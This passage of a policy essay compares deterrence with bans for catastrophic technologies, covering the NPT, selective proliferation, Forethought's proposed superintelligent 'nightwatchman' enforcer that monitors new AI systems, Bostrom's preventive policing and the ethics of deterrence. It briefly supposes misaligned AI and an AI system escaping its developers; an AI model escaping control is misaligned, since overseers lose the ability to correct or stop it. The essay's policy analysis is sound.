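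Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a path to cooperation. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt in development unless someone could detect and stop cheating, and they think the ability to sabotage projects would supply the means. They therefore expect common rules to grow out of mutual threats. MIRI comes closer to starting with the rules. It cites a 2023 proposal by its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development, whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Both approaches ultimately rely on strikes against someone's computers, but they differ in whether the communities agree beforehand on what would justify one.

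## What common rules a deterrent order would still need

Nuclear rivals have relied on agreed rules as well as deterrence, so their record does not show what deterrence can do by itself. For most of the nuclear age, a treaty has limited who may hold the weapons, and agreements between the holders have made accidents and misunderstandings less dangerous. Armed communities with no common rules would be relying on deterrence alone, which the nuclear powers stopped doing after two decades.

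### Keeping the holders few

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise to negotiate towards disarmament and not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to acquire them. They let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that no material goes missing from their power stations and laboratories, and in return they may buy and develop nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Any member can leave on three months' notice. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003.

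The treaty began as a bargain between enemies. According to Scheinman (2021), after China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, the American government set aside talks about transferring nuclear weapons to Europe for NATO's defence and turned to talks on a global treaty. Soviet leaders joined these talks partly because they did not want Germany or Japan to have the bomb.

The treaty limits the number of states with nuclear weapons, and therefore the number of pairs that could fight a nuclear war. Its inspections let a state show its neighbours that it isn't building a bomb, which gives them less reason to strike preventively.

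Some scholars think American protection did the most to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Under extended deterrence, a state promises to defend an ally with its own nuclear weapons. MIT Security Studies Program's *Nuclear Proliferation Will Haunt ‘America First’* describes this as the most successful American tool against proliferation. Federation of American Scientists' *Don’t Let American Allies Go Nuclear* estimates that perhaps 40 more states could build nuclear weapons. Many are American allies or partners, and the paper attributes their restraint partly to confidence in American promises and partly to American pressure. Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, says Washington used to threaten to withdraw its protection or impose sanctions if an ally's weapons programme went ahead. He lists West Germany, Italy, Australia, South Korea and Japan among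 the allies whose nuclear ambitions Washington contained.

Protection can't be the whole explanation. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their nuclear ambitions although neither formally belonged to an alliance. Argentina and Brazil, two rivals without an American nuclear guarantee, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Protection and inspection also depend on each other, since a protector needs to know whether its ally is keeping the agreement, and an ally will give up weapons more readily if its neighbours do the same. *Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance* (Montgomery and Yoshihara, 2026) treats the two as mutually reinforcing. There is less evidence that the treaty's disarmament promise helps. Scheinman finds the record largely inconclusive on whether disarmament by the nuclear powers slows the spread of the weapons.

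Communities that value their independence would find the Argentine and Brazilian arrangement easier to copy than the American one, because Argentina and Brazil inspect each other and neither needs a protector. But the arrangement involves only two states, and neither had weapons to give up.

The NPT itself is in trouble. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that diplomats from 130 states met for four weeks that spring and failed to agree on a final document, the third such failure in a row. The United States wanted the text to say that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. States that accept inspection expect some safety in return, and the attacks weaken that expectation even among governments that distrust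 Iran.

### Making rivalry safer

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a hotline in June 1963. Two months later they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty strictly limiting their defences against missiles, so that neither could hope to attack and then shoot down the retaliation. This protected the second-strike capability on which Waltz's argument rests. Later agreements cut the arsenals, and the world's stockpile fell from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000 today.

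Waltz credited nuclear weapons with keeping the peace. Merry reports in *A TNI Classic* that Waltz argued in a 2010 debate with Sagan that abolishing them would "make the world safe for the fighting of World War III", although he thought shrinking the arsenals was prudent. The timing partly supports him, because the superpowers avoided war from 1945 to 1963 with almost no agreements of this kind. But those years included the crises over Berlin and Cuba, and the superpowers had fewer confrontations that dangerous afterwards. Both sides acquired secure second-strike forces at about the same time as they made the first agreements, so the record can't show whether the forces or the agreements made the later years less dangerous.

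India and Pakistan have a telephone line between their military headquarters, and officers used it to arrange the ceasefire of 10 May 2025. After India accidentally launched a missile in 2022, however, nobody used the line to warn Pakistan, according to Bloomberg. Such a line costs almost nothing and can end a fight that deterrence has failed to prevent, but only if officers use it.

Washington and Moscow have let most of their limits lapse. New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) found no treaty in force and no negotiations under way in late September. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid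 EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from Russian state media, reported that Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war or should fight one. Reagan and Gorbachev said the same in 1985, but they followed it with a treaty that destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

### Arming selected allies

Doubts about American protection have revived the idea that trusted allies should have their own nuclear weapons. In November 2025, Moritz Graefrath and Mark Raymond of the University of Oklahoma argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should encourage Canada, Germany and Japan to build them. Vandenbroeck reproduces their case in *Selective Proliferation Will Strengthen the Global Order*. They argue that all three countries are stable and have professional armed forces under civilian control, so they should be less prone to accidents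 and reckless decisions than most new nuclear states. China may doubt that the United States would risk nuclear war over East Asia, but a Japanese threat would be more credible because Japan is in the region. Under their proposal, the three countries would legally withdraw from the NPT and consider promising never to use nuclear weapons first.

Graefrath and Raymond do not expect many other states to follow, because states usually build nuclear weapons in response to a neighbour they already fear. They accept that South Korea might follow Japan, and suggest that Germany and its allies could keep Poland from following by sharing control of nuclear weapons.

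The idea is older than the NPT. In 1965, when some officials wanted exceptions for friends, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, replied that nobody could control the spread so selectively. Dalton renews this objection. If Washington armed its friends, China and Russia could arm theirs, and friends can change. The United States overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s because it needed help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan then became a source of nuclear technology for North Korea, Iran and Libya. Jacobin's *The Return of Nuclear Proliferation* (2025) also criticizes Graefrath and Raymond for underestimating how willing America's rivals would be to respond in kind.

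Dalton thinks the danger of a preventive strike on a new nuclear state would fade only once it had perhaps 100 survivable weapons, far more than Waltz thought necessary. Montgomery and Yoshihara argue that Washington would have to help an ally reach the nuclear threshold quickly, cross it safely and build an adequate force, while holding off the ally's enemies. That could be a greater burden than providing the protection the weapons were supposed to replace.

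For *Friendly Proliferation*, Chevreuil (2026) interviewed 42 American experts about the idea. Twenty-one said its outlook in their circles was negative, 15 said it was mixed or improving, 4 said it was positive, and 2 said nobody discussed it. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more opposed than specialists in regional politics or grand strategy. Thirty thought official adoption unlikely, but seven expected that the US government might quietly tolerate an ally's nuclear weapons.

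The war against Iran has strengthened the motive to arm. Foreign Policy In Focus' *More Nuclear States Is Not a Recipe for Greater Security* opposes selective proliferation, but claims that nobody would have attacked Iran if it had nuclear weapons. That claim is too confident, because India struck nuclear-armed Pakistan in 2025, although those strikes lasted four days and did not aim to destroy a weapons programme. Other governments may still conclude that nuclear weapons would protect them from attack.

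Adding three careful holders of a deterrent would by itself add little risk. If each holder has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of starting a catastrophe, going from nine holders to twelve raises the total yearly risk from 0.9 to 1.2 percent. Losing the rule that stops everyone else from acquiring a deterrent would matter far more. Selective proliferation is also a poor model for a world of many communities, because it lets one great power decide which of them deserve a deterrent.

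### An enforcer with very few powers

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a single international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and punish violators, with no state able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. Both the American and Soviet governments would have had to trust an authority they might not be able to resist. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed.

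*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, returns to the idea for a future in which people settle other stars and form far more self-governing communities than the Earth could hold. Forethought wants every settlement to have a watchman like Nozick's "night-watchman state", which does nothing except protect people against force, theft and fraud.

It first argues that news of a galaxy's conquest might take millions of years to reach the neighbours, and that their response would take longer still. Each neighbour might also prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. In the deterrence condition, a penalty that arrives after millions of years adds almost nothing to C for a ruler who cares about the present.

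Even if defence were strong enough to prevent any conquest, a settlement could harm the others in ways that punishment would not repair. It might waste resources in a race to claim more territory, or create suffering on an enormous scale. It might also destroy everything within reach. Physicists have speculated that empty space could be in an unstable state, and that triggering its collapse would start a bubble of destruction expanding at the speed of light. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but if it is, there would be nobody left to retaliate.

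Small risks would then add up. If each settlement had a one-in-a-billion chance of ever causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 percent with a billion settlements, and with ten billion it would be almost certain.

Forethought therefore proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, with overwhelming power in the settlement that follows. It would have these tasks:

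- It would stop the inhabitants from breaking a short universal code that protects property and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering.
- It would monitor heavy industry, computing and new AI systems, so that nobody could build something able to defeat it.
- It would let no further spacecraft leave without a copy of itself.
- It could enforce contracts between settlements if both sides asked for this, and might collect taxes for shared projects.
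- It would accept changes to the code from a legitimate authority, for instance after a general vote.

Otherwise the inhabitants could live as they liked. The argument from distance doesn't apply to communities on Earth, which are close enough to respond within hours. But a pandemic or a misaligned AI system might leave few people able to retaliate, so the argument from irreversible harm still applies.

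Forethought admits that the proposal could lock in a bad code. A broad code might prevent moral progress, while a narrow one might leave gaps for a clever offender. Making the code easy to change might be safer, but then the wrong people might change it.

Another danger is that every copy of the watchman could share the same fault. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. If every settlement uses the same design, there is a 1 percent chance that all the watchmen are flawed. With 20 independent designs, it is almost impossible for all of them to be flawed, but there is an 18 percent chance that at least one is. Using different designs is therefore safer if the fear is that watchmen will become tyrants everywhere, but riskier if one unguarded settlement could destroy the universe.

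The watchmen would also need to monitor a great deal, possibly including every large industrial site. Forethought suggests that they could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another. It would not trust any present government with such powers, and would probably oppose the scheme unless engineers could guarantee that the AI would enforce only the narrow code. No such guarantee exists for any powerful AI system today, so this condition rules out building such an enforcer soon.

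### Policing people and governing states

Bostrom's remedies for a vulnerable world apply to Earth and don't require superintelligence. The first is preventive policing, which stops people before they act. In an extreme version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers review the flagged cases. Bostrom calculated that this would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1 percent of world output.

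Preventive policing does not stop governments from attacking each other, and Bostrom notes that strong control at home has helped states fight their bloodiest wars. His second remedy is therefore a global authority able to settle disputes over vital interests. It could order all states to dismantle a weapon and could inspect them for as long as necessary, or it could keep its own arsenal in case someone cheated.

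If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, the two remedies would have to work together, and every community would have to watch its members. Bostrom compares a state that refused on privacy grounds, even one that was otherwise well run, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Such surveillance would reach much further into a community's life than an inspection of its army, and a religious order that forbade cameras would have to give up that rule.

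Bostrom accepts that surveillance could help despots and that a captured world government might never allow another political experiment, but he does not say whether the protection is worth the danger. Under the deterrence condition, the danger is so serious because the chance of retaliation r is zero if nobody can punish the enforcer, and even a small gain is then enough to tempt it.

How much danger is acceptable depends on how likely an enforcer is to prevent catastrophe and how likely it is to become a permanent tyranny. Suppose armed communities face a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, and an enforcer would lower it to 0.1 percent but have a 0.2 percent yearly chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Over a century, the chance of catastrophe would be 63 percent without the enforcer and about 10 percent with it, but the enforcer would add an 18 percent chance of tyranny. The enforcer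 is therefore the better choice unless tyranny would be about three times as bad as catastrophe. If the yearly chance of tyranny were 1 percent, the enforcer would be the worse choice even if tyranny were only nine-tenths as bad. Nobody can estimate the chance of tyranny from experience, because no such enforcer has existed.

A narrower mandate would reduce the danger. Bostrom also suggests checking the backgrounds of staff in some biological laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. An authority that could inspect those companies would have far less power over everyone else than one that watched every home.

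### Threatening the innocent

Deterrence also coerces people, and most of those it threatens have done nothing wrong. A retaliatory strike on a city would kill children, prisoners and opponents of the government that ordered the first attack. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to preventing road accidents by tying babies to the bumpers of cars. Drivers might become so careful that no baby was hurt, but tying babies to bumpers would still be wrong.

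The political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), thought this comparison missed something, because people under nuclear threat, unlike the babies, can live ordinary lives. He still held that destroying a city in retaliation would be murder, and that threatening to do so was wrong in itself. He defended the threat only as a response to a "supreme emergency", a danger so close and so terrible that a community may break rules it would otherwise keep. He thought nuclear weapons had made the emergency permanent, and that states had a duty to look for a way out.

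Walzer's defence of deterrence applies to people who already face a nuclear enemy. It gives much less support to communities still choosing between a ban and mutual deterrence, because if they chose deterrence they would create the emergency that is supposed to excuse the threat.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a case in which only a sincere intention to retaliate will prevent a devastating attack, but retaliating would be wrong because it would kill innocent people to no purpose. Many people believe that intending a wrong act is itself wrong, yet forming this intention would probably save everyone. Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. He also argued that a good and rational leader might be unable to form the intention, knowing that there would be every reason not to retaliate if the attack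 came. Such a leader would have to become a worse person or leave the decision to someone less scrupulous.

Kavka's argument depends on the threat being likely to work. When the victim can't trace an attack, the threat prevents fewer attacks, and retaliation may kill people in a community that didn't attack. This weakens both the moral and the practical case for deterrence.

### Communities that never agreed to the risk

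Nuclear war would also kill people in countries that no one had threatened. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* how smoke from burning cities would affect crops, livestock and fisheries. In the largest war they modeled between the United States and Russia, more than 5 billion people could starve within about two years. In some of the wars they modeled between India and Pakistan, more than 2 billion could starve. India and Pakistan have about 1.7 billion people between them, so hundreds of millions of those deaths would have to occur in other countries.

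These figures are based on the assumption that international food trade stops, and they depend heavily on how much smoke rises high enough to stay in the air for years. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos led by Jon Reisner modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that much less smoke would rise that high and that the climate would change only slightly. Other researchers dispute the team's assumptions about how much fuel would burn.

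Whether deterrence saves more lives than it loses can depend on the estimate used. Hellman put the yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war between 0.02 and 0.5 percent. If such a war would starve 5 billion people, that risk amounts to an average of 1 million to 25 million deaths a year. If nuclear weapons prevent a war on the scale of the Second World War, with 70 million deaths, every thirty years, they save about 2.3 million lives a year. Deterrence then saves more lives than it loses at the low end of Hellman's range, but loses far more than it saves at the high end. The balance is considerably better for deterrence if Reisner's team is right about the smoke.

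Averages also don't show who bears the risk. A country with no nuclear weapons and no enemies benefits somewhat from peace between the great powers, but it has no say in how many warheads they keep or how quickly they can fire them. Under Nozick's principle, it has a partial complaint. An arsenal that might be launched on a false alarm resembles his roulette wheel, so bystanders could at least demand safer handling.

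A ban also coerces innocent people, since inspectors would enter the laboratories of honest scientists and make them give up useful work. This burden is usually far smaller than starvation, and it falls mainly on those who want to use the technology. NPT members also accepted their inspections by joining. The comparison is less favourable to a ban when governments enforce it with bombs or with sanctions that impoverish a whole population. A community that never joined would then suffer under a rule it had not accepted, much as a neutral country suffers from someone else's war.

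### Deterrence for some weapons, bans for others

Communities could rely on deterrence for capabilities whose use can be traced to the attacker and whose harm stays near the target, and ban the rest. Conventional missiles meet both conditions. The ban would cover contagious pathogens, mirror bacteria and AI systems that their makers may be unable to control.

Nuclear weapons pass the first test but pass the second only in small numbers. Baum estimated that the world could hold about 50 without risking a nuclear winter. If 200 communities had ten warheads each, the total would be 2,000, or 40 times that limit. Even communities that relied entirely on nuclear deterrence would therefore need to agree on a limit to their combined warheads, and would need inspectors to count them.

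Deterrence and a ban can support each other. Parties to a ban could promise to punish anyone who used the forbidden weapon, as Nixon did when he gave up germ weapons and kept nuclear ones. Small communities would first have to agree on who must respond.

They would also need investigators that both the accused and bystanders could believe. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons offers a model. In 2018 its members gave it the power to say who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and in 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. A shared finding can raise r as well as q, because allies are more willing to act on evidence that does not come from the victim alone. But the Syrian finding came three years after the attacks, and the main penalty was the loss of Syria's voting rights in the organization.

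Governments would need a faster channel for reporting accidents. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, they agreed on a convention that obliges them to warn others of nuclear accidents whose effects may cross borders. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents. One government could use such a channel to tell another that an AI system had escaped, before the damage began to look like an attack. In a crisis, the warning would be as hard to believe as any other denial. The sender could support it by handing over the system's records, but only if it had kept them and the two sides had already agreed on how to check them.
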